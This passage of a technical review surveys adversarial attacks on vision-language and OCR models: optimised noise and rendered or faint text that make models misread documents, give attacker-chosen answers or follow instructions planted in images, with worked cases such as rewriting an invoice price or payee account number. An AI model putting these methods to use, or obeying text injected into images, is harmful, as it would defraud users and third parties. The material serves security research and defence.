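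s + 0.3 × (0.74 − s) ≤ 0.339, which gives s ≤ 0.167

At most 17 of the 100 descriptions can therefore have received full marks. The same calculation gives at most 13 for GPT-5 and 15 for Gemini-2.5.

Even full marks do not necessarily mean an exact match. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) prints a judge prompt, from the same line of research, with instructions not to penalise differences in phrasing or small variations in detail. Under that prompt, an output with one wrong character in an account number could still get full marks.

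The answers to the science questions were much closer to the target. Their average similarity almost equals the success rate, so nearly every success must have scored close to 1. The models evidently answered "None of the above" or something equivalent. This was not chance, because noise that aimed only at the phrase's embedding produced it at most 2 per cent of the time. But the phrase is a common answer to multiple-choice questions, and the language prior supplies most of it once the model has produced the first word.

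Ding and colleagues also used a "soft" criterion, which is relevant to whether the models read the text or merely output it. They had each model describe both the picture of the drawn phrase and the altered photograph, then compared the two descriptions. A typical description of the drawn phrase would mention a black background displaying the words "Search ICML website". By this measure, the attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time on GPT-4o, with an average similarity of 0.442. This suggests that the model often processed the altered photograph as an image with writing on it, which is closer to reading than the recitation that white-box noise seems to cause. But the similarity threshold was again 0.3, so a description could pass with some of the words wrong.

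### Success rises with the resemblance to drawn text

Loose scoring can't explain the gap between the two studies. Liu and Lao's lowest grade requires only a fragment of the theme, which is at least as lenient as a similarity of 0.3, yet their attack reached only 1.1 per cent. The studies also attacked different models, but Liu and Lao's were small open models that had helped to shape the attack, and these should have been easier targets than the other study's commercial ones.

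The methods differ more. Ding and colleagues ran several older attacks in the same description test. For attacks that need a target picture, they used their own picture of the drawn phrase. The table shows the success rates under the hard criterion.

| Attack | How it represents the phrase | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini-2.5 | Claude-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | Picture of the text, through the decoder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
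| Agent-Attack (Wu and colleagues) | Embedding of the sentence | 3% | 7% | 4% | 0% |
| M-Attack | Picture of the text | 32% | 29% | 65% | 6% |
| FOA-Attack, a related method | Picture of the text | 42% | 22% | 69% | 3% |
| CoTTA | Picture, sentence and faint letters | 74% | 53% | 81% | 7% |

The first row supports Liu and Lao's suspicion about the decoder. AnyAttack never planted the phrase, even with a clean picture of the phrase as its target. Agent-Attack did slightly better, although its target, the sentence's embedding, is a poor one for an image. M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which match the altered picture directly to a picture of the text, succeeded far more often.

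The 2023 attack by Zhao, Pang and colleagues used the same picture of text as its target but scored 0 per cent on all four models, so the picture alone is not enough. Their attack relied on one encoder at a time, whereas M-Attack uses several encoders and random crops, which favour features that work in any position. Words emerged in Bailey and colleagues' moving patches, which suggests that letters are such features.

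Ding and colleagues measured what each part of CoTTA contributes by removing the parts one at a time and repeating the test on GPT-4o. Without the faint letters, the success rate fell from 74 to 54 per cent. Without the comparison with the picture of the text, it fell to 22 per cent, even with the letters still there. Without the comparison with the sentence's embedding, it fell only to 70 per cent, and the average similarity rose slightly, from 0.339 to 0.348. With 100 pictures, a four-point difference could easily be chance.

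During the attack, CoTTA also adds a little noise to its target picture of the text to bring the picture's embedding closer to that of the phrase. Leaving this out reduced success to 68 per cent, a drop that could again be due to chance.

Most of the effect thus comes from making the photograph look like a picture of text. The noise does this for the encoders, and faint but real letters do it for the victim model. CoTTA therefore falls between a noise attack and a rendered-text attack, and its results provide little evidence about noise that contains no letter shapes.

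### When the output has to be exact

In *Repeat-After-Me* (September 2026), another group, Chen, Tsai and colleagues, tested CoTTA on tasks that require exact output. They used 100 scanned documents, each with an ordinary question from the user. The altered document was supposed to make the model issue a particular tool call, a structured command that other software carries out. A call to pay a bill, for instance, might need an account number, a payee code, a date and an amount. A program checked that the function's name and every detail were correct, so near misses counted as failures.

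CoTTA succeeded in 10 per cent of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro and never on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. When the goal was to make a model reveal a private detail from its instructions, it succeeded in at most 1 per cent of cases on any of six models.

These tasks were harder than describing a picture, and not only because of the spelling. The models were told to call the tool only if the user's request required it, so some may have recognised the attacker's text and ignored it. But they could make the exact call when the text was clearly legible and had been refined over many attempts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each did so in 47 per cent of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 85 per cent.

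CoTTA works only on small images of the size its surrogates accept, which may have handicapped it on documents. Chen and colleagues therefore built a stronger transfer attack. They used three complete open vision-language models as surrogates, optimised the noise for the exact target string and set no limit on the noise's strength. The attack never succeeded on any of the six victim models.

Noise built on several models, including Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3.5-4B, failed on larger versions of those two, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B. In Han and colleagues' experiments with web agents, noise had transferred well between closely related models, but there the model only had to choose a picture and click on it. Chen and colleagues suggest that small differences in how models split text into tokens, format a conversation or choose the next token are enough to stop a long string from transferring.

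Chen and colleagues also tested how faint legible text can become before it stops working. They wrote the instruction on a band at the top of the page and varied the band from black to almost the colour of the page. At the faintest setting, the success rate fell from 47 to 0 per cent on both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but only from 85 to 77 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The faintest band had a brightness of 238. If the letters were white, as the black band at the other extreme suggests, they differed from it by 17 levels, just over CoTTA's budget of 16. So plain text may work at nearly that strength on some models without any optimised noise. The wording was developed with high-contrast text, so wording developed for faint text might do better on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

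No published transfer attack appears to have used random account numbers or wallet addresses as targets. Much of the later work still uses ordinary pictures as targets. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), for example, makes models describe a pizza as elephants. A direct test would run CoTTA with a new random string for each picture and search the answers for that string. High success rates seem unlikely, because DeepSeek-OCR and other vision-language models misread many random strings even in clear print, and the faint letters are harder to read.

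## Changing words and numbers already in the image

Editing text already in a picture differs from planting new text because the strokes are there, the model already reads text at that spot, and the wrong text may be very close to the right text. A 3 resembles an 8 with gaps on its left side, and "hire" is one letter away from "fire". Prominent text interfered with noise meant to make a model identify a different person or product, but an attacker who wants to change the text itself can build on what is there.

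Such an attacker may want to degrade the text, making the transcription wrong in any way, or to rewrite it, replacing chosen characters with other chosen characters while the rest of the transcription stays the same. If the jacket's tag shows 48213, any of the 99,999 other five-digit readings counts as degradation, but an attacker who wants to change the 2 to a 9 succeeds only if the transcription is 48913.

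### Replacing words in scanned documents

The early attacks targeted optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts images of text into characters. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, used the weights of Tesseract, a popular open-source OCR system. Tesseract reads a line at a time. For every three pixels of the line's width, its network gives a probability for each possible character, or for a blank. The software then merges repeated characters and removes the blanks, so the sequence c, a, a, blank, t, t becomes "cat". Many sequences reduce to the same text, and their probabilities add up:

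p(t | x) = Σₐ ∏ᵢ p(aᵢ | x)

Here x is the image, t is the text, and a runs through all the sequences that reduce to t. To make Tesseract read a target text t′, Song and Shmatikov looked for an altered image x′ that minimises

−c · log p(t′ | x′) + ‖x′ − x‖²

The first term favours the target, the second penalises changes to the image, and c sets the balance between them. This method has no fixed noise budget, so its results are hard to compare with those obtained under budgets of 8/255 or 16/255.

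One test used 120 pairs of words with opposite meanings and similar spellings, such as "ascend" and "descend", in 16 fonts and styles. Tesseract read a word as its opposite 79 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the font and style, and the rate was at least 90 per cent in 14 of the 16.

Noise that changes even two letters has to suit the whole line. The noise that turns the "in" of "include" into "ex" may fail on "internally", because the network's response to a letter depends on the letters around it. For the same reason, pasting in ready-made adversarial images of single characters did not work. *FAWA* (2020), which describes a later attack, also found that changing one character requires altering its surroundings.

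Song and Shmatikov then altered whole documents. In an email inviting Hillary Clinton to a dinner, Tesseract read "Tuesday, May 19" as "Thursday, May 21", "5 minutes" as "50 minutes" and the signature "Terry" as "Jerry". It read the rest of the email correctly. The new date was plausible because the sender was in town from 19 to 21 May. In another email, two changes from "increase" to "decrease" reversed what the text reported about American troop numbers in Afghanistan.

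*Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) describes a test of Tesseract on 100 printed four-letter words in pure black and white. Flipping a single pixel made Tesseract read about half of them as a different English word. This shows that its readings were fragile, but any dictionary word counted as a success, so the test doesn't show how well an attacker can choose the new word. Flipping a pixel from white to black also changes it by the full 255 levels.

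### Noise disguised as a watermark

Noise is easier to see on white paper than in a photograph. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, therefore confined it to the shape of a watermark, or to the edges of the letters, where it looks like a printing defect. They attacked an open OCR model for Chinese that can output 5,989 characters. In each of 158 newspaper sentences, they tried to replace one character in the model's output with a similar-looking one of opposite meaning. One example changes "drive on the left" to "drive on the right". Each pixel could change by up to a fifth of the full range (51/255).

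The noise was computed with the model's weights, and the resulting images were also run through Tesseract. The table gives the share of images that produced the chosen text and the share that the system misread at all.

| Where the noise may go | Attacked model: chosen text | Attacked model: any error | Tesseract: chosen text | Tesseract: any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the image | 92.4% | 93.7% | 19.6% | 84.2% |
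| Inside a watermark | 60.8% | 61.4% | 19.0% | 88.0% |
| Inside a watermark, darkening only | 52.5% | 53.2% | 19.6% | 88.6% |
| Inside a watermark already drawn in grey | 55.1% | 71.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Along the edges of the letters | 87.3% | 88.0% | 19.6% | 83.5% |

When the attacked model misread an image, it nearly always produced the text the attacker had chosen, except with the grey watermark. Tesseract misread at least four in five images, but produced the chosen text for at most one in five. Even without optimised noise, a plain grey watermark made Tesseract misread 17.1 per cent of the sentences.

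A success rate of almost 20 per cent on a different system is still far above chance. The new character always resembled the old one, so noise that thickens or thins the right strokes may make both systems read the same new character. The noise limit was also more than three times the 16/255 common in attacks on photographs, and only one character had to change in each sentence.

Cleaning the image often stopped the noise from producing the chosen text but still left the original text misread. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, cut the success rate of unrestricted noise from 92.4 to 2.5 per cent, but it blurred the letters so badly that 99.4 per cent of the readings were wrong. Strong JPEG compression left the success rate at 38.6 per cent for unrestricted noise and 56.3 per cent for noise along the letters' edges.

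Chen and Xu also made the model read the driving licence number NHL12506717 as NAL12505717, which changes two of its 11 characters. They altered revenue figures in a company's annual report as well. These are single examples without success rates.

TrOCR, a more recent OCR model from Microsoft, shows the same difference. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, Beerens and Higham found it highly vulnerable to attacks that degrade its output and somewhat less vulnerable to targeted changes.

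### Forcing answers about invoices

Some document models answer questions about a page without transcribing it first. In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attacked two small open models that do this, Pix2Struct and Donut. They used 1,000 invoices with five questions each and assumed that the attacker knows the model's weights and the question. An attack succeeded only if the model's answer matched the target exactly. When they attacked one question per invoice, they succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time on Pix2Struct with a budget of 8/255, and just under 80 per cent on Donut with 32/255.

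For Donut, they replaced the usual loss, which had stopped improving before the model gave the target answer. The new one compares the model's raw scores, z, for the possible tokens at each position i of the target:

Lᵢ = maxₖ zᵢ[k] − zᵢ[yᵢ]

Here yᵢ is the target token, and the maximum is the score of the model's current highest-scoring token. The loss is zero wherever the target token already has the highest score. Suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit and the attacker wants it to read $139.00 as $189.00. Only the second digit contributes to the loss, so the search doesn't also optimize for higher confidence in the other four.

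Controlling several answers on the same invoice was much harder. With two target answers, the success rate on Donut fell almost to zero, while on Pix2Struct it fell more gradually as the number of targets grew. The attack had little effect on answers to other questions.

The target answers were phrases like "No Answer", "Unclear" and "Try later". Pintore and colleagues say that the method extends to any string, including false amounts, but they did not test any. The results also don't show that the models misread the invoice. When the noise was confined to a small square in the bottom-right corner, with a budget of 96/255, the attack still succeeded almost every time on Pix2Struct, but less than 20 per cent of the time on Donut. A patch there would leave most fields of an invoice untouched, so the noise must often have controlled the answer without changing the printed text that the question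 was about.

### Aiming noise at one line of text

In a transfer attack on text, the position of the noise on the page matters greatly. *Omni-Attack*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, describes an attack that first finds the text that answers a given question, such as "What is the date of the receipt?" A text detector draws a box around each piece of text. The attack then erases one box at a time and asks a vision-language model the question again. If the model can no longer answer correctly, the erased box contained the relevant text. The attack changes pixels only in that box and a narrow margin around it.

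The table shows how the choice of region affected the success rate at 16/255.

| Where the noise may go | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The exact text box | 38.3% | 19.0% |
| The box and a margin of half its shorter side | 38.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with boxes that a person checked and corrected | 41.0% | 20.3% |
| The box and a margin of twice its shorter side | 36.5% | 17.8% |
| The whole image | 1.5% | 0% |

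The width of the margin hardly matters, but spreading the noise over the whole image ruins the attack. *Omni-Attack* attributes this to the risk that the noise targets other information in the picture. The surrogates' resolution probably matters too, because they take images only 224 to 384 pixels across. If a 378-pixel surrogate receives a whole receipt 1,500 pixels wide, a date 100 pixels wide shrinks to about 25 pixels. If it receives only the box, the date fills the input.

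The 38.5 per cent success rate probably measures how often the victim gave the attacker's chosen answer, but not how often it matched that answer exactly. A language model invented a plausible wrong answer to each question as the target. According to Paper Notes' *Omni-Attack*, an online summary of the paper, an attack succeeds only if the victim gives that answer, and the rate covers only questions that the victim had answered correctly from the clean image. However, what the success rates measure is not entirely clear, because the published prompt for the judge does not specify whether answers are compared with the attacker's text or the true one. The judge is also told to compare meanings and ignore minor differences in format.

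Paper Notes also gives results for six models at 8/255. The first column is for MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, and the second is for questions that require reading text.

| Model | Questions about pictures | Questions about text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.8% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 67.1% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 65.8% | 22.8% |
| Claude 3.7 | 15.5% | 4.6% |
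| Claude 3.5 | 13.9% | 4.3% |

Text was harder to change on every model, though part of the difference may come from the question format. In a multiple-choice question, the victim model only has to pick the wrong option, without spelling out any text. In one of *Omni-Attack*'s examples with text, the victim saw a sign for a university hall and chose "ACADEMIC HALL" from four options.

Paper Notes gives two other reasons. CLIP-type surrogates are weak at reading text, and images of text have fewer pixels that an attacker can usefully change. On a pure black-and-white page, white pixels can only get darker and black ones only lighter, which halves the range of possible changes.

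An earlier version of the work, the 2025 workshop paper *Transferable Visual Adversarial Attacks for Proprietary Multimodal Large Language Models* by Hu, Yu and colleagues, shows a similar gap. It reports success rates for changing image captions of up to 84.8 per cent on GPT-4o and 47.1 per cent on Claude 3.5, with noise limited to 8/255. The rates for text recognition were only 31 and 24 per cent, even with twice as much noise allowed. Compared with these figures, the 2026 attack did better on GPT-4o and worse on Claude 3.5, but the two versions may have used different questions and scoring.

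All the commercial models in these tests are now old. M-Attack-V2 has changed how GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 describe whole scenes, but there appear to be no published results for Omni-Attack's text method on models of that generation.

### Working from the returned text alone

An attacker who sees only a service's replies can fairly easily make it misread text by using visible changes. *When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) added up to five small accent marks to short sentences, using an evolutionary search to choose the marks and their positions. With five marks, TrOCR's output differed from the input by 12 character edits on average, but people could still understand most of the altered sentences. *AIRRI* (Salaun, Ayon and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to stop students from copying assignments into chatbots, changed the text's spacing and opacity and added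 stripes and dots. These changes raised Tesseract's character error rate on nine university assignments from 2.3 to 100 per cent. Neither paper tried to make the OCR model read a particular false text.

Sun and colleagues attempted both goals with faint noise in their August 2026 pilot on DeepSeek-OCR. They counted a page as degraded only if its transcription had a similarity ratio of at most 0.05 with the clean one. None of the nine English pages they completed met this threshold at a noise budget of 8/255. The threshold is very strict. A transcription of the original length with half its characters wrong could still score about 0.5, so the noise may still have damaged transcriptions that didn't meet the threshold.

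The worst failure came from a demonstration page outside the formal test. DeepSeek-OCR began to repeat a passage about children in a classroom, and the transcription grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters. The similarity ratio fell to 0.057, so only about 1,000 characters were still in matching blocks, but even this page narrowly missed the threshold.

No attempt at rewriting succeeded. On the Chinese pages that Sun and colleagues used for this test, the noise left the transcription unchanged. On another demonstration page, the transcription shrank from 4,182 to 1,151 characters, but the requested phrase never appeared. Both demonstration pages show that the model can break down without the attacker controlling the wording. The researchers had not yet run their comparisons with random noise, extra compression and repeated clean images, so it's uncertain how much of the damage came from the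 optimisation.

The attack had very little information to work with. Each of its 20 steps used eight queries to test four random patterns and one to check the updated image. With one query for the clean page, that makes

1 + 20 × (2 × 4 + 1) = 181 queries.

The pilot is only weak evidence that rewriting is impossible, because it estimated the gradient from four random directions. In an image with 3.1 million values, such an estimate would typically have a cosine similarity of only about √(4/3,100,000), or 0.001, with the true gradient, even if the loss were smooth. An attacker who made many more queries, or searched only the pixels around a single number, might do better.

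### One digit of a price or a whole account number

Suppose an invoice shows a price of $139.00 and asks for payment to account 4071926358. One attacker, the seller, wants an assistant to read the price as $189.00. A second attacker wants it to read the account number as 8530627291, their own account.

The first change turns a single 3 into an 8. Making it look like an 8 to a person would mean drawing the missing strokes in black, but a budget of 16/255 can darken white paper only from 255 to 239. So the noise has to exploit the model's uncertainty between the two shapes, which is probably greater than its uncertainty between digits with little in common, such as 4 and 0. The account number requires nine such changes, because the old and new numbers match only in their sixth digit. Several of those nine pairs look nothing alike.

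If each change works 90 per cent of the time, the price attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the account attack 39 per cent. If each change works 40 per cent of the time, the account attack succeeds about once in 3,800 attempts. These estimates assume that the changes succeed or fail independently and that the remaining digits stay correct.

The seller also has more targets to choose from. A reading of $199.00 or $839.00 would bring in extra money too, so the seller can try several and keep whichever is easiest. The other attacker needs the number of a real account. Even with ten accounts to choose from, the closest number would usually match the printed one in only two or three places.

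An invoice often repeats the price in a subtotal and a total, so changing only one of these figures leaves sums that don't add up. Changing them all may be difficult, because Pintore and colleagues found that controlling even two answers at once was almost impossible on Donut. An account number may appear only once, but many include check digits that let software reject a number with a few wrong digits.

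Changing both words and numbers seems feasible for an attacker who has the model's weights. Song and Shmatikov changed a date, a number and a name in one email, and noise has made other models output whole sentences chosen by the attacker. Attackers without the weights have sometimes managed to change a single character, as in Chen and Xu's test on Tesseract. None of these experiments replaced a whole account number without using the model's weights.

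## How rendered text compares with noise

In a rendered-text attack, adding a second paper tag with the number 48913 may be enough to make an assistant give that order number. To change the target to 48914, the attacker only has to redraw one digit, whereas a noise attack would need a new search. But the model may read 48913 correctly and still answer 48213.

### Why drawn text is precise

Developers train vision-language models to read text using millions of images paired with the text they contain, and the training penalises a model for reading a 9 as a 4. Models from different companies therefore learn almost the same link between shapes and characters, even though their weights differ. A printed 9 exploits this shared ability, unlike noise that forces a string, which exploits the weights of one model.

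Rendered text helps most when a model can't use language patterns to predict the text, as with a random wallet address, because each legible character removes most of the uncertainty about what that character is. If a model reads each character correctly 99.5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it reads a 40-character address correctly 82 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-OCR's errors on random letters showed that not every model reads that accurately.

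Because encoders share this ability, the same words can mislead very different ones. In tests reported in *SCAM* (2025), misleading words in photographs lowered the accuracy of one version of OpenAI's CLIP from 99.2 to 33.9 per cent, and that of a SigLIP encoder from 99.7 to 87.3 per cent. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that visual instructions which hijacked one web agent also worked on others without further adjustment.

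Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, used how well one model could read text to predict how other models would respond to it. They had a language model write 100 versions of an instruction, placed each in pictures of indoor and outdoor scenes, and measured how confidently an open model could transcribe it, using the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct text. Noise attacks minimise the same kind of loss, but this study used it only to compare wordings, without computing gradients or changing individual pixels. Versions that were easier to transcribe tended to succeed more often across ten models from four companies.

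### How large and upright the letters must be

Ling and colleagues also tested how well printed instructions work when they are small, tilted or seen from the side. They put the text on everyday objects, such as a paper bag, in two simulated environments, a city and an indoor scene. They counted an attack as successful if the model's reply contained a target word, such as "No". This is looser than requiring an exact match and doesn't show that the model read every word. Ten volunteers rated the text's legibility from 1 (unrecognisable) to 5 (very clear).

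The table shows the average success rate over both environments and six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All six are now old.

| Condition | Average success | Legibility to people |
|---|---|---|
| Object fills 13% of the image, upright, seen from the front | 94% | 5 |
| Object fills 9% of the image | 73% | 5 |
| Object fills 5% of the image | 38% | 4 |
| Object fills 3% of the image | 8% | 2 |
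| Text rotated by 10° | 81% | 5 |
| Text rotated by 20° | 70% | 5 |
| Text rotated by 45° | 48% | 5 |
| Seen from an angle of 20° | 90% | 5 |
| Seen from an angle of 45° | 64% | 4 |
| Seen from an angle of 60° | 47% | 3 |

Rotating the text by 45 degrees cut the success rate by about half, although the volunteers still gave it the top rating. Ling and colleagues attribute the drop to the models' difficulty with rotated text. They describe the attack as robust up to 20 degrees, but at that angle the average had already fallen by 24 points.

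The researchers repeated some of the tests with real printed text and a camera on a small vehicle. At a viewing angle of 60 degrees, the average success rate was only 15 per cent, and no model exceeded 31 per cent. This contradicts their claim that the attack remains highly robust to changes of viewpoint. Moving the text from one metre to five metres away lowered the average from 93 to 23 per cent, and strong motion blur lowered it from 92 to 41 per cent.

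In digital images, the size of the letters in pixels is a more useful measure. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, drew black text on white images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and recorded how often four models followed it. Text in a 6-pixel font had little effect on most of the models. Compliance rose quickly as the font grew to 10 or 12 pixels and then levelled off, so the models probably began to read reliably at around 8 to 10 pixels. Digits 10 pixels wide, like those on the jacket's tag, usually belong to a font of about 18 pixels and should be easy to read. Random noise, lower contrast and moderate blur made little difference, but heavy blur greatly reduced compliance. The researchers measured how often the models obeyed the text, not how accurately they could transcribe it, so these limits are only indirect evidence of what the models could read.

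*Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) reports a similar effect of size on a LLaVA model with 72 billion parameters. Drawn text meant to make the model answer "sorry" succeeded 2 per cent of the time in 8-point type and 69 per cent in 20-point type. At quarter opacity, the success rate of the large text fell to 25 per cent. Even at that opacity, black letters differ from a white background by 64 levels, four times the common noise-attack budget of 16/255.

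### Reading the text and acting on it

A model can read the second tag perfectly and still ignore it. For the attack to work, the model must read the text and then act on it, either by accepting a false statement or by obeying an instruction:

P(success) = P(reads the text) × P(acts on it, having read it)

If the assistant reads the false tag correctly 95 per cent of the time and chooses it over the original tag in 40 per cent of those cases, the attack succeeds 38 per cent of the time. The success rate alone doesn't show which of the two probabilities is low.

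Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, drew text on a picture of a tiger and tested both whether models could read it and whether they would follow it. All the models he tested, from the small PaliGemma to GPT-4o, could read the text. When the text was an instruction to say hello instead of describing the picture, only the larger models (a 72-billion-parameter LLaVA, Qwen-VL-Max, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) followed it. Only the two GPT models followed a harder instruction to respond as if the tiger were a cat.

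That test used a single picture, but the "sorry" experiment showed the same pattern. LLaVA models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters never gave the attacker's answer, even when the text was large and fully opaque. A small model can therefore seem resistant to drawn text because it is bad at following instructions.

Wording can also affect whether a model follows instructions in an image. Ling and colleagues told ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao that each model's name was Nova, then asked them to count stoplights in a picture. Text in the picture instructed them to answer "No" instead. ChatGPT and Claude tended to obey, while the other two kept counting. All four obeyed when the text addressed Nova and ignored it when it addressed only a model named Bob. The models had to read the name to respond differently, so the wording changed whether they obeyed text they could already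 read. This was a small demonstration, and current models may behave differently.

Safety training can stop a model from acting on text it has read. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026) examined 50 images of harmful requests written in a 6-pixel font, all of which had failed on GPT-4o. In 35 cases the model couldn't read the text, and in 10 it refused the request. After the researchers made the text easier for models to read, reading failures fell to 10, but refusals rose to 28, and only one request succeeded.

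A false order number gives a model no such reason to refuse. Whether the added text changes the model's answer seems to depend on how clear the other evidence in the picture is. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) added misleading speech or on-screen text to videos. Their benchmarks included WorldSense, which has multiple-choice questions that combine sound and picture, and MMA-Bench, which includes questions about what is visible. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer.

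| Model | WorldSense, no attack | WorldSense, added speech | WorldSense, added text | MMA-Bench visual questions, added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 17.7% | 60.6% | 73.2% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.6% | 48.3% | 49.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.5% | 43.4% | 56.7% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 32.2% | 41.0% | 1.5% |

Speech raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's share of attacker-chosen answers on WorldSense from 9.53 to 43.41 per cent, and on-screen text raised it to 56.72 per cent. But text had almost no effect on the model's answers to MMA-Bench questions about visible objects. Without an attack, it answered 97 per cent of those questions correctly, compared with 69 per cent on WorldSense, so it may rely on added text mainly when it is unsure of the answer. Uncertainty may not explain the whole gap, because WorldSense offers a few options while MMA-Bench has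 49 possible labels.

A second tag on the jacket falls between these cases. The original tag clearly shows 48213, but a viewer can't tell from the picture which tag carries the order number. An attacker who can cover the original tag removes the conflict.

### Text made to fit the scene

Large letters across the middle of a photograph look suspicious, so *SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) tried to make misleading text look like part of the scene. GPT-4o was given the picture, a question about it and the correct answer, and it chose a plausible wrong answer and a surface where writing might naturally appear, such as a wall, a sign or a T-shirt. An image generator then drew the words there. In one example, it wrote "veggies" on the wall above an ice-cream freezer to mislead a model about the freezer's contents.

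Choosing the words and their position also made the attack more effective. In preliminary tests, text worked best when it was a possible answer to the question and related to something in the picture. When the question was about a towel's colour, the word "gray" influenced the answer most when it was near the towel.

In *SceneTAP*, an average of 33.8 per cent of GPT-4o's answers counted as successes for the paper's attack, compared with 23.4 per cent for text in the centre of the picture and 19.1 per cent for text in the margin. But 15.8 per cent counted as successes even with no added text, because the model sometimes answered wrongly, so the attack itself added about 18 percentage points. The researchers also printed the words and placed them in four real scenes, where the words misled several models, including GPT-4o. These are individual examples and don't give a success rate.

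An attacker is limited in what they can write if the text has to fit the scene. SceneTAP used one to three simple English words, and a 40-character wallet address on a wall would attract attention. ChatGPT rated the naturalness of SceneTAP's pictures at only 4.7 to 6.1 out of 10, depending on the dataset, though text placed in the centre scored at most 3.3. An order number on a paper tag is easier to disguise, since people expect to find one there.

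### When noise and text compete

In March 2021, researchers at OpenAI showed that CLIP could mistake an object for something else if a paper label on it named the other thing. Fort, in *Pixels still beat text* (2021), a post on his own site, then tested whether noise could override such a label. He used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. CLIP chose the category c whose description was closest to the picture:

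c = argmaxₖ cos(f(x), h(tₖ))

Here f is the image encoder, h is the text encoder and tₖ is the description of category k. CLIP classified 87.4 per cent of the pictures correctly without labels, and all 10,000 correctly when Fort pasted the handwritten name of the correct category onto each one.

Fort then used CLIP's gradients to change the pixels. In one example, a label reading "bird" made CLIP classify a dog as a bird, and barely visible noise then changed the answer to "frog". Fort could repeat this several times, adding a new label and then new noise, and CLIP's answer generally matched whichever came last.

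The noise could change CLIP's answer without altering the written word. In one example, CLIP classified a picture labelled "deer" as an "automobile" with 98 per cent confidence when all the pixels could change, and with 96 per cent when the label's pixels had to stay the same. When Fort could change only the label, the noise often failed to change CLIP's answer. CLIP could still read the word to some extent, although the label's small area may also have limited the attack. *Omni-Attack* later got its best results by confining noise to printed text, but its questions were about the text itself.

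Fort used noise to select one of ten categories, which takes 3.3 bits of information. CLIP doesn't write text, so he could not test whether noise can make it produce an exact string. In an earlier post, *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, Fort found that noise aimed at one category also raised CLIP's scores for related descriptions. This suggests that the noise carried the category's meaning rather than the spelling of its name. His result shows that noise can beat text when the attacker has the model's weights, as he did, and needs only a category.

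Two later studies compared noise and text on complete vision-language models and reached opposite results. Zhu asked the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA to identify the breeds of 500 cats and dogs, with four options for each animal. The attacker wanted the model to pick one particular wrong breed. The text attack drew an instruction in letters faint enough to stay within the noise budget and placed them in areas of even colour, where they would be clearest.

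He computed the competing noise in two ways. The first used a smaller LLaVA as the surrogate and raised the probability of the wrong breed's name. This surrogate had the same vision encoder as the victim, which should have helped the noise to transfer. The second moved the picture's embedding towards the average embedding of the wrong breed. The table gives the best success rate for each method.

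| Noise budget | Faint text | Noise from the smaller LLaVA | Noise towards the breed's embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37.6% | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 16/255 | 65.4% | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| 32/255 | 76.6% | 9.4% | 12.6% |

The noise figures come from a version of the attack that could alter the image after the model had resized and cropped it. When the attack could alter only the original image, it succeeded between 4.0 and 5.4 per cent of the time. That is hardly better than no attack, when the model got 9 per cent of the answers wrong, or about 3 per cent for each wrong option. Zhu reported the best of several text sizes and numbers of repetitions, which favours the text, but this choice alone cannot explain a gap of more than 50 points at 16/255. His noise also came from a single surrogate, while newer transfer attacks combine several.

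Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), who call their attack CrossMPI, found that noise did far better. It tries to make a model treat the user's picture and question as if they were a different picture and question. For example, the model should behave as though someone had shown it a sheep and asked which animal it was. Using the weights of a surrogate, the attack minimises

−log p(y | x + δ, q) + α Σₗ ‖Hₗ(x + δ, q) − Hₗ(x\*, q\*)‖²

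where q is the user's question, x\* and q\* are the attacker's picture and question, and y is the target answer. Hₗ stands for the surrogate's internal state at layer l, and α sets the weight of the second term. The sum covers three layers in the middle of the model, where information from the picture and the question comes together. A further term discourages very fine patterns, which tend to transfer poorly.

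At an average budget of 16/255, the noise succeeded 66.4 per cent of the time across six models and three sets of pictures, compared with 1.6 per cent for an existing drawn-text attack. The target in each set was a sheep, a cat or a phone, so this again tested categories.

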